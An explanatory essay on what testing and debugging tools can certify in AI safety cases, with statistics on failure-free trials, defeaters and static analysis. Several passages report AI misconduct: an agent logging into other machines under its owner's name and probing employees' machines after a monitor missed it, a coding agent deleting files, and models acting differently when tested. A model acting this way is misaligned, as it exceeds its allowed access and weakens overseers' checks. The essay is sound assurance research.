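# What Debugging Tools Can and Cannot Certify in an AI Safety Case

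## Safety cases, debugging tools and the claims they serve

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and some medical devices, usually before a decision such as whether to license a plant or sell a product. Since about 2024, companies and governments have also taken an interest in safety cases for advanced AI models.

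AI developers also have many debugging tools. A debugging tool is any method a developer uses to find, locate or explain a fault. Some trace a model's output back to parts of its input, some read the model's internal states, and some run the model and record what it does. A developer who finds a fault this way can try to fix it. A safety case needs evidence that a particular failure does not happen, or happens rarely enough to accept, and this is harder to get. When a debugging tool finds no fault, whether that result supports a safety claim depends on the tool and the exact wording of the claim.

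### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in industries such as energy and transport traditionally showed that their plant was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey the rules without examining the safety of the whole system.

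Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, and the scope specifies the system and conditions the case covers. The evidence consists of test results, expert reviews and other records, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusion that the system meets the objective. In their sketch for a general-purpose AI model, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The scope is a single model, open to anyone with a free online account, with an allowance for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Throughout, the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer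 has to argue that it is safe enough.

Safety cases for AI are still more of an aim than a practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers' versions have drifted far from the engineering practice they are based on.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is an assurance case whose claim concerns safety. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, divides an assurance case into a claim that states the property at issue, evidence about the system and its surroundings, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is usually a tree in which the top claim rests on smaller claims, and each claim at the bottom rests on a test report, a log or some other record.

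Take a company that sells a coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs code on a customer's computers with little supervision. The company wants to claim that the agent alters data without authorisation in fewer than one task in 100,000. A small piece of its safety case might read like this:

- Top claim: for the next three months this version of the agent, with its present permissions, will alter data without authorisation in fewer than one customer task in 100,000.
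- Argument: the top claim holds if the agent's test record is clean, if the test tasks resemble customers' tasks, and if there were enough of them to support a rate this low.
- Subclaim 1: the agent made no unauthorised change in any test task. Evidence: a comparison of the files before and after every task.
- Subclaim 2: the test tasks are a fair sample of customers' tasks. Evidence: a record of how the company drew them from last quarter's logs.
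- Subclaim 3: there were enough test tasks. Evidence: a statistical calculation.
- Defeater, aimed at the evidence for subclaim 1: the comparison covers only the project folder, so it would miss a deletion anywhere else on the disk.

A reviewer has to weigh the evidence for each subclaim, such as whether a file comparison really shows that nothing changed, and check that the subclaims logically establish the top claim. Rushby would keep these two tasks separate. Once the evidence for a subclaim passes some threshold of credibility, the reviewer accepts it as a premise, and the premises should then strictly imply the conclusion. Rushby argues against steps in which the subclaims merely suggest the claim above them, because nobody has a good way to estimate how far they fall short of proving it.

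The fragment has this kind of gap, because its sample comes from last quarter and its top claim is about next quarter. To close the gap, the company has to add a claim that customers will keep using the agent in much the same way, and find evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call such an addition a side claim, and suggest writing an empty one into an unfinished case as a reminder that something is missing.

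Each extra claim adds doubt. When the subclaims are independent and strictly imply the claim above them, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each to get the confidence in that claim. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the three subclaims and the side claim can be only about 81% sure of the top claim.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the requirement that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

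*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a customer's log of an unauthorised deletion. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the fact that the file comparison stops at the project folder. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The switch from last quarter to next quarter is an example.

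The developer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case so that it no longer applies. Some doubts will remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or knowingly accepted it as a residual doubt.

A draft safety case can have many defeaters. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a trial safety case for a fictional firm that lets a coding agent write software for robots that work alongside people. One unresolved defeater, which they rate as high in severity, is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that part of the case relied on the agent's lack of "basic situational awareness", a term too vague to tell what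 would confirm or defeat the claim, so the tests could be designed or read to favour a desired answer.

The word "authorisation" in the running example needs the same care. Before it runs the tests, the company should decide whether a customer's request to tidy a folder gives the agent permission to delete an old backup. If it waits until after the tests, it can choose the answer that favours it.

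### Presence claims and absence claims

A presence claim is a claim that a fault or behaviour exists. An absence claim is a claim that a fault or behaviour does not exist, or occurs below a stated rate. The company's figure of one task in 100,000 is an absence claim.

One confirmed example is enough to establish a presence claim. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes what appears to be the same incident. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another place on the disk, so a program that empties it carelessly can delete files elsewhere. A news report doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a mistake by the user. But if an engineer recreates the folders, gives an agent the same task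 and watches it delete the files, the engineer has shown that the agent can do this. A million clean tasks afterwards would affect estimates of how often it happens, but they wouldn't refute the presence claim.

Reproducing a failure does not identify the fault that caused it, though. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers in practice define a fault by the change that makes the failure go away. Countless other changes would have done the same, and two fixes for the same failure can have different effects elsewhere in the program. So "the agent deleted these files" is a presence claim, while "we have fixed the problem" is an absence claim about every other input that might trigger the same problem.

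A clean report, meaning that a tool found no fault, cannot settle an absence claim by itself, because a faulty system can produce one too. The failure may be too rare to have turned up. An agent that wrongly alters data once in 10,000 tasks, ten times the company's limit, has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure. The test oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct, may also be bad, like the file comparison that ignores most of the disk. Rushby illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a faulty system passes its tests 5% of the time when the oracle is sound and 30% of the time when it is bad.

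Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, testers try to cause failures by using extreme values or heavy loads. In operational testing, they draw tests at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. Debug testing may well find more bugs, but it gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is once they are fixed, and it can waste effort on failures that users would almost never encounter. A week of testing the coding agent on strange folder structures might expose a dozen faults without giving the company a figure to compare with one in 100,000.

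### Three families of tools

Attribution methods score how much each input feature or internal component contributed to a model's output on a particular input. One simple version removes a part and runs the model again. If *f(x)* is the probability that the agent issues a delete command after reading the instructions *x*, the score for one sentence is *f(x)* minus the same probability with that sentence removed. Other versions use calculus to estimate the effect of small changes to every part at once. If the highest score goes to a line about clearing out old data in a project's notes, the developer has a possible cause to test, and can reword the line, rerun the task and see whether the deletion stops.

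A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property in a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while producing its output. To build one, the developer collects activations from tasks with known labels, such as "authorised change" and "unauthorised change", and fits a weight to each number. For a new task, the probe multiplies the activations by the weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The developer can send high-scoring tasks to a human reviewer or have the system block the action. The quality of the labelled examples limits the probe, and a high score may reflect something that only correlated with the label in those examples.

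Behavioural tests assess a model only by what it outputs or does. They require a set of tasks, an environment to run them in and a grading rule, and they produce a record of passes and failures, often with a transcript of each run. Developers use them to find failures and check repairs. For instance, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other running machines under its owner's name. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

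### Four readings of 10,000 clean trials

Suppose the company runs its coding agent on 10,000 tasks and finds no unauthorised changes. People might take that result to support any of four statements, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. The testers saw no failure. This is a report of what they observed, and an honest log is enough to back it up.
2. The agent passed the suite. Now the tests themselves have to be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence that the oracle works, that the test procedure is sound and that the tested software is the actual software. They also want the count stated as successive failure-free trials with no other failures observed, since almost any system will eventually pass 10,000 tests if nobody minds the failures along the way.
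3. Failures will be rare in use. This is a prediction about tasks that nobody has run yet. It requires trials that resemble customers' work, and enough of them for the rate in question, and 10,000 are too few for a rate of one in 100,000.
4. Failure is impossible. No number of trials can establish this. The company would need a reason that lies in the design, for example that the agent has no means of writing to the data at all, along with evidence that the barrier holds.

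"The agent passed the suite" and "failures will be rare" can sound similar in a summary for managers. The second is a prediction and needs evidence about customers, which a list of test results does not contain.

### How a debugging result enters the case

A debugging result can serve in the company's safety case as a defeater, as support for a narrow claim, or as support for an absence claim.

Debugging tools are well suited to producing defeaters. If an engineer reproduces a deletion outside the project folder, the company has to answer it. One failure in 10,000 trials is ten times the claimed limit of one in 100,000, so the top claim cannot stand without further work. The failure does not disprove the claim, because an agent exactly at the limit would fail at least once in about a tenth of such 10,000-trial runs. Bloomfield and Rushby compare arguing against a case to attacking a computer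 system, where the attacker needs only one way in. A tool does not have to be dependable for this purpose. It can miss nine faults in ten and still be useful when it finds one, because the engineer can confirm the finding by reproducing it.

Debugging tools can also easily support narrow claims. Replaying 200 tasks in which the old agent deleted files can show that the repaired agent did not delete those files in those 200 runs. An attribution score and a rerun in which the deletion stops can support the claim that a particular sentence triggered a particular deletion. Claims like these can sit low in the tree, provided that the claim above them does not implicitly cover tasks that nobody examined.

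Tools have to meet the highest standard when they are used to support an absence claim. Here the company offers a clean report as evidence that unauthorised changes are rare, so a reviewer will want to know how often the tool would have caught one, and whether the agent behaves the same way in testing as it does at work. Suppose a probe raises no alarm in 10,000 tasks. Until someone has tested the probe on an agent that does alter data wrongly and counted the alarms, the result could mean either that the agent is safe or that the probe does not work.

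## What a run of failure-free tests can show

Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction and may miss a whole class of critical cases.

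Dijkstra wanted to know that every multiplication would be right. For a safety case, statistical evidence that failures are rare is often enough. If the tests are a random sample of real use, a long run without failures makes a high failure rate implausible, although the system may still contain bugs.

### The 3/n bound

Let *p* be the probability that the coding agent makes an unauthorised change in one task, drawn at random from customers' work. If the company runs *n* such tasks and they are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

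(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the company's limit of one in 100,000. Lowering the bound to the limit takes about 300,000 clean tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299,572. If each task takes ten minutes, that is 50,000 hours of running time, or about three weeks on 100 machines. A company could afford this, provided it can find enough representative tasks and check every result.

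Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the number of failure-free tasks the company needs to about 460,000. If it decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 474,000 tasks for 95% confidence.

The 95% figure describes the test procedure. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks or more often would complete 300,000 tasks without a failure at most 5% of the time. The figure is not the probability that this particular agent is within the limit, which also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand. Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in a million tasks, a tenth of the rate the company claims, would still fail at least once in about 26% of such runs.

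### Aircraft and the figure of 114,000 years

The bound becomes much less useful when failures have to be extremely rare. The best-known case is civil aviation, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of around 10^−9 (one in a billion) per flight hour. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the number with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If ten subsystems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, and none of these failures should be expected during the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10^−9 per hour.

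Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, the system would run for about 10^10 hours before failing. With ten copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10^9 hours, or 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years.

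Later authors usually round this to 114,000 years and attach it to the target of 10^−9 per hour. Butler and Finelli's calculation instead uses ten copies of a system that fails about once in 10^10 hours, but both calculations give 10^9 hours of elapsed time. Even this figure is optimistic, because a test that stops at one failure has large statistical errors. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10^−9 failures per hour requires 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single copy.

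Some proposed targets for AI are just as infeasible to demonstrate with failure-free tests. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million per year. Showing that would take about 30 million years of deployment without a catastrophe.

### Prior belief and debugging history

Engineers usually know who built the system and how, and they have watched it improve as they fixed it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined whether such knowledge could replace the missing test hours.

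They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer who initially treats every value of λ alike, and then sees *t*₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of surviving *t* more hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

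When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Someone who wants the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

An observer who starts out more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. They tried two prior beliefs that were strong enough. One gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before any testing, and the other gave it 49.9%, so the test added at most about four percentage points.

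A good track record doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the new system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

Reliability-growth models instead fit a curve to the failures found during debugging and use it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

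Testing finds frequent faults early and rare ones late. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Most reliability growth models also assume that fixes work, but a bad fix can make the program less reliable.

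In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work after about twenty years and found its basic message still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but then other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also explained that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers commonly credited them with one, often a failure probability of 10^−4 or 10^−5 per demand. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

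A company can run thousands of copies of a coding agent in parallel, which nobody can do with an airliner, so it can demonstrate failure rates that looked too low to establish by testing in 1993. It is then more likely to have trouble meeting the assumptions behind the bound.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test tasks match the operational profile. If 1% of customers' tasks involve Windows junctions (the linked folders from the file-deletion reports) and the test suite has none, an agent that destroys data in one of every 100 such tasks could pass 300,000 tests without a failure. Its real failure rate would be one in 10,000, ten times the limit. More tests from the same suite wouldn't reveal these failures.

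Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 to 0.19 for textual similarity to each other, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The comparison shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but not how much they differ from real attackers' requests, which the benchmarks were designed to imitate.

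Trials also have to be independent. If the company writes 12,000 tasks and makes 25 variants of each, it has 300,000 runs, but an agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others too. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per task and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 300,000 runs are equivalent to about 88,000 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, since the correction comes from the theory of variances and doesn't strictly apply to a count of zero failures.

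Real use may also involve repeated attempts, whereas a test often covers one attempt at a time. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. A clean record here means that the agent failed all ten trials at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures rest on an assumption the test doesn't check, that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before.

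The bound also depends on judging each result correctly. If the company's file comparison catches only half of the unauthorised changes, a clean run bounds only the failures that the comparison can catch. The bound on all failures is then twice as high, at 6/*n*, and the company needs 600,000 clean tasks. If nobody knows what share the comparison catches, the company can't calculate that bound. Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

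Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists software updates, exposure to attackers and the build-up of stored data among the things that can make the future unlike the past. If the agent fails on task 250,000 and the company repairs it, the earlier clean tasks came from a different agent. The company has to start counting again, or argue that the repair could not have affected anything else. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested also breaks the assumption, because it may behave differently in tests than at work.

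### Tests chosen to provoke failure

Debug testing may find more bugs than operational testing but, as Frankl and colleagues noted, it gives no failure rate. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks on strange folder structures and the agent wrongly alters data in 12 of them, or 1.2%. If one customer task in 50 has such a structure, these failures alone come to about 24 per 100,000 tasks, far above the company's limit. If only one task in 100,000 does, they come to about one failure in 8 million tasks. The test results are the same in both cases, so the tester also needs to know how often customers' tasks involve such structures.

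A tester who knew how often each kind of task occurs in use and in the test suite could reweight the results to estimate a failure rate. People trying to break a system seldom know either number. They also choose each attempt based on the last one. Kaur therefore counts an expert's series of a hundred connected attempts as a single trial, and a second trial requires someone to start again from scratch.

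In other branches of engineering, passing a harsh test can show that a system would pass a milder one. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular combinations of events, often without excessive load. An agent that copes with a million files in a folder may still fail on an empty one. They regard stress testing of software as mainly an aid to debugging.

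### The likelihood ratio of a clean report

A search for faults can still provide evidence about whether a particular fault is present, even though it gives no failure rate. How much evidence depends on how often the search would have found the fault. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is the probability of getting one if the fault is present, divided by the probability of getting one if it is absent:

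(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The new odds that the fault is present are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The clean report is strong evidence against the fault if the ratio is near zero and no evidence if the ratio is one.

Take a tool that looks for a hidden flaw in the coding agent and wrongly flags 1% of sound agents. Before using it, a reviewer puts the chance of the flaw at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The value of a clean report then depends on the tool's sensitivity:

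| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.01 | about 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.51 | about 11% |
| Unknown | anywhere from 0 to 1.01 | anywhere from 0 to about 20% |

If the tool's sensitivity is unknown, the reviewer may have learned nothing. Assuming a middling value such as 50% would make the result depend on a guess, and the guess matters more when the company repeats the test. If each run of the tool independently has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, ten clean reports give a ratio of about 1 in 900. If the reviewer instead treats every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the ratio is only about 1 in 10, because a useless tool would also produce ten clean reports.

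The strength of evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models, as well as on its sensitivity. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns that each succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, and its failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. The other succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, and its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore objects to reporting an attack success rate alone. Estimating sensitivity requires a model known to have the fault, and few laboratories report such estimates.

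If a model completes 520 test prompts without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. The same test can therefore provide good evidence about a common failure but almost none about a rare one.

### Understanding the design

Airliners get certified without 114,000 years of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is possible because engineers also examine the design. They work out what could go wrong, write requirements that prevent it, and check that the software meets those requirements. This gives them grounds to believe that the software has few or no faults, and given that belief, a feasible amount of testing provides stronger evidence.

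For example, Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults. If the system then runs for *n* hours without failure, they calculate that it will probably run for another 10*n*. An assessor with no other information could make only an even bet on another *n*. The manufacturer can therefore build assurance year by year rather than establish it for the fleet's whole life at the start. If the fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year without failure then supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more of the risk, and they defend the method only when the initial confidence has a sound basis in the design.

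Aviation's record largely supports them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. The fatal failures came from the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Careful study of a design can therefore produce very reliable software that does the wrong thing.

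This approach is difficult to apply to AI models because training produces their behaviour from examples, without anyone designing it in detail, and engineers cannot yet explain how a model will work in every circumstance. If attribution methods or probes could provide that explanation, a developer might gain some of the prior confidence that an aircraft engineer has. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present. They recommend relying on the AI component as little as possible and using simpler components, which engineers can understand, to check what it does and block anything unsafe.

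For the coding agent, such a guard could be a short program outside the model that allows changes only in folders the customer has approved. The company can't multiply the agent's failure rate by the guard's, because they may both fail on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. But Rushby reports a result that avoids this problem when the guard is simple enough that it may have no faults. The probability that both fail on a given task is then no more than the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the agent attempts an unauthorised change in one task in 1,000, and the company has good reason to put the chance of any flaw in the guard at 1%, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000. The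 company could then meet its limit with only a few thousand tests of the agent, though it would also need a convincing argument for the 1%.

The method works best when a simple program can recognise the unsafe action. A list of approved folders can prevent deletions elsewhere on the disk, but it can't protect an old backup the customer wanted to keep if that backup is in an approved folder. Self-driving cars are harder still, because a guard against collisions has to detect other vehicles and usually needs its own AI to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different kinds of sensor and model for such guards and restricting the conditions in which the car may drive. These measures make the system less dependent on any one AI component, but trust in the system still depends partly on components that nobody fully understands.

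## When a tool's clean report counts as evidence

If nobody knows a tool's sensitivity, its clean report may have a likelihood ratio close to one and so provide almost no evidence. Aircraft and car engineers have two established ways to deal with this. They can use a tool whose method covers every possible run of a program, so it can't miss a fault of a stated kind. Or they can qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it works well enough for a particular job.

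### Sound and unsound analysis

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Suppose a variable *x* can only be 1, 3 or 5 when the program reaches a certain line. A simple analyser might record only the range, 1 to 5. This is an over-approximation, because it includes every value that can occur along with some that can't. If the next line divides by *x* − 5, the analyser correctly warns of a possible division by zero. If the line divides by *x* − 4, the analyser gives the same warning, but it is a false alarm because *x* is never 4. If the line divides by *x* − 7, the analyser gives no warning, and no run of the program can divide by zero there.

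An analyser is sound for a class of faults if it reports every fault in that class. A sound analyser has 100% sensitivity for that class, so a clean report means the analysed code contains no such faults.

If test runs happen to produce only the values 1 and 3, any failure they reveal is genuine because those values really occur, but the tests miss the bug in the division by *x* − 5. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* explains that under-approximation, as in testing, can miss bugs but doesn't produce false alarms, and that the reverse is true of over-approximation.

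### Proving that flight software has no run-time errors

Astrée is a sound analyser that checks C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, a 132,000-line program, had no such errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

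Logicians established in the 1930s that no automatic method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it can produce a runtime error. Astrée's developers therefore accepted false alarms so that the tool would miss no such errors. One false alarm per 100 operations would leave 1,000 doubtful cases in a program with 100,000 operations.

Delmas and Souyris used the tool Astrée at Airbus to prove that no run-time error can occur, not to search for errors (*Astrée*, 2007). They therefore had to investigate every alarm. An ignored alarm could also hide another error. Suppose a program writes to position *i* of an array with four slots, and *i* can be as high as 10. An out-of-bounds write might set a neighbouring variable to zero, and a later division by that variable would fail. Astrée warns about the write but not the division, because after the first warning it considers only the runs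 in which the write was valid.

The Airbus engineers' main example is a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one routine that made Astrée's estimated ranges for its variables grow enormously. Astrée's developers had to add an option to fix this, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then had Astrée analyse an interpolation routine separately for each position in its table, which reduced the number to 11.

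One of the 11 alarms pointed to a real fault. The program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum, although the values could have changed in between. Delmas and Souyris report that a user who was not an expert in the method could reduce the number of alarms to zero.

The proof still depends on what the engineers told the tool. They supplied a range for every outside input and a maximum number of cycles for the main loop, and they rewrote or removed some of the assembly code. If a sensor can deliver a value outside its declared range, the proof doesn't cover that case. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson distrusts any analysis that rests on an assumption nobody can readily check, such as an analysis of a C program that assumes all array accesses are within bounds.

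A proof also covers only the property someone chose to prove. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software used wheel rotation to detect that the aircraft was on the ground, and allowed reverse thrust only then. The aircraft aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end of the runway. The software met its requirements, so a run-time error analyser would have reported nothing.

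*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, advises developers of the most critical software to consider protection that operates while the program runs, because static analysis alone may not be enough, even for run-time errors.

Sound analysis works best when engineers tailor the tool to a narrow family of programs. Astrée, for example, doesn't handle programs that request memory as they run. A successor, AstréeA, targets programs whose parts run concurrently. *INS*, a project page from France's national research agency (ANR), reports that after four years of development AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, but raised many alarms.

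### Bug finders that accept missed faults

Coverity, which began selling a static analyser in 2002, made the opposite choice. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, its engineers' 2010 account, describes a tool that was deliberately unsound. It looked for violations of simple rules, such as code that acquires a lock and never releases it. The tool could skip any kind of code that caused too many false alarms or was too hard to analyse, including whole files. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code between them had licensed it.

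The first law of bug finding for Coverity's engineers was "No Check = No Bug". In the final count of warnings, a file that the tool skipped looks the same as a file without faults. Before the tool could check any code, it had to find it. Coverity first tried replaying the commands that a customer used to build a program, but this failed when customers used unfamiliar build systems. The tool then had to parse the code. Real compilers accept many constructions that the official language doesn't allow, and programmers use them. One such construction in a file that all the others include could make the tool reject the entire program. The usual remedy was to cut out the offending piece before analysing the rest.

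Coverity's engineers had learned to expect bugs in any large system that nobody had checked before. If the tool found none, they first suspected that they had set it up wrongly. A customer who wanted to use a clean report in a safety case would need a record of what the tool had analysed and a measurement of how many known bugs it catches in code like the customer's.

Bug finding can have a rigorous theory of its own. In classical program logic, a proof shows that every state a program can reach lies within some set *Q*. If *R* is the set of states that the program can actually reach, the proof establishes

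*R* ⊆ *Q*

Incorrectness logic, which O’Hearn (2020) developed for reasoning about bugs, reverses this:

*Q* ⊆ *R*

Now every state in *Q* is reached by some real run. In the earlier example, *R* is {1, 3, 5}. To prove that dividing by *x* − 5 can fail, we need only show that 5 belongs to *R*, without working out the other values. Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* that a tool built on such a logic has no false positives, because the bugs it reports are reachable. Its reports therefore establish that a bug is present, but the lack of a report proves nothing about the states the tool left out.

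### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have extended sound analysis to neural networks. The property they most often try to prove is local robustness. Take a network *f*, an input *x* and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

where *f* gives the network's classification and *x*ᵢ is the *i*th number in the input. If *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, the proof covers every version of that photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. This is far more than anyone could test. But it doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle, and it doesn't establish that "stop sign" was the correct answer.

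Over-approximation causes false alarms here too. Suppose two units in a network both copy the same pixel, which can vary from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit will calculate an output range of −0.1 to 0.3. If a negative output means a different classification, the verifier can't prove robustness, although the network is robust.

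More exact verifiers split the problem into cases. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the verifier fixes which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear function. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90, so the verifier has to rule out huge groups of them at once.

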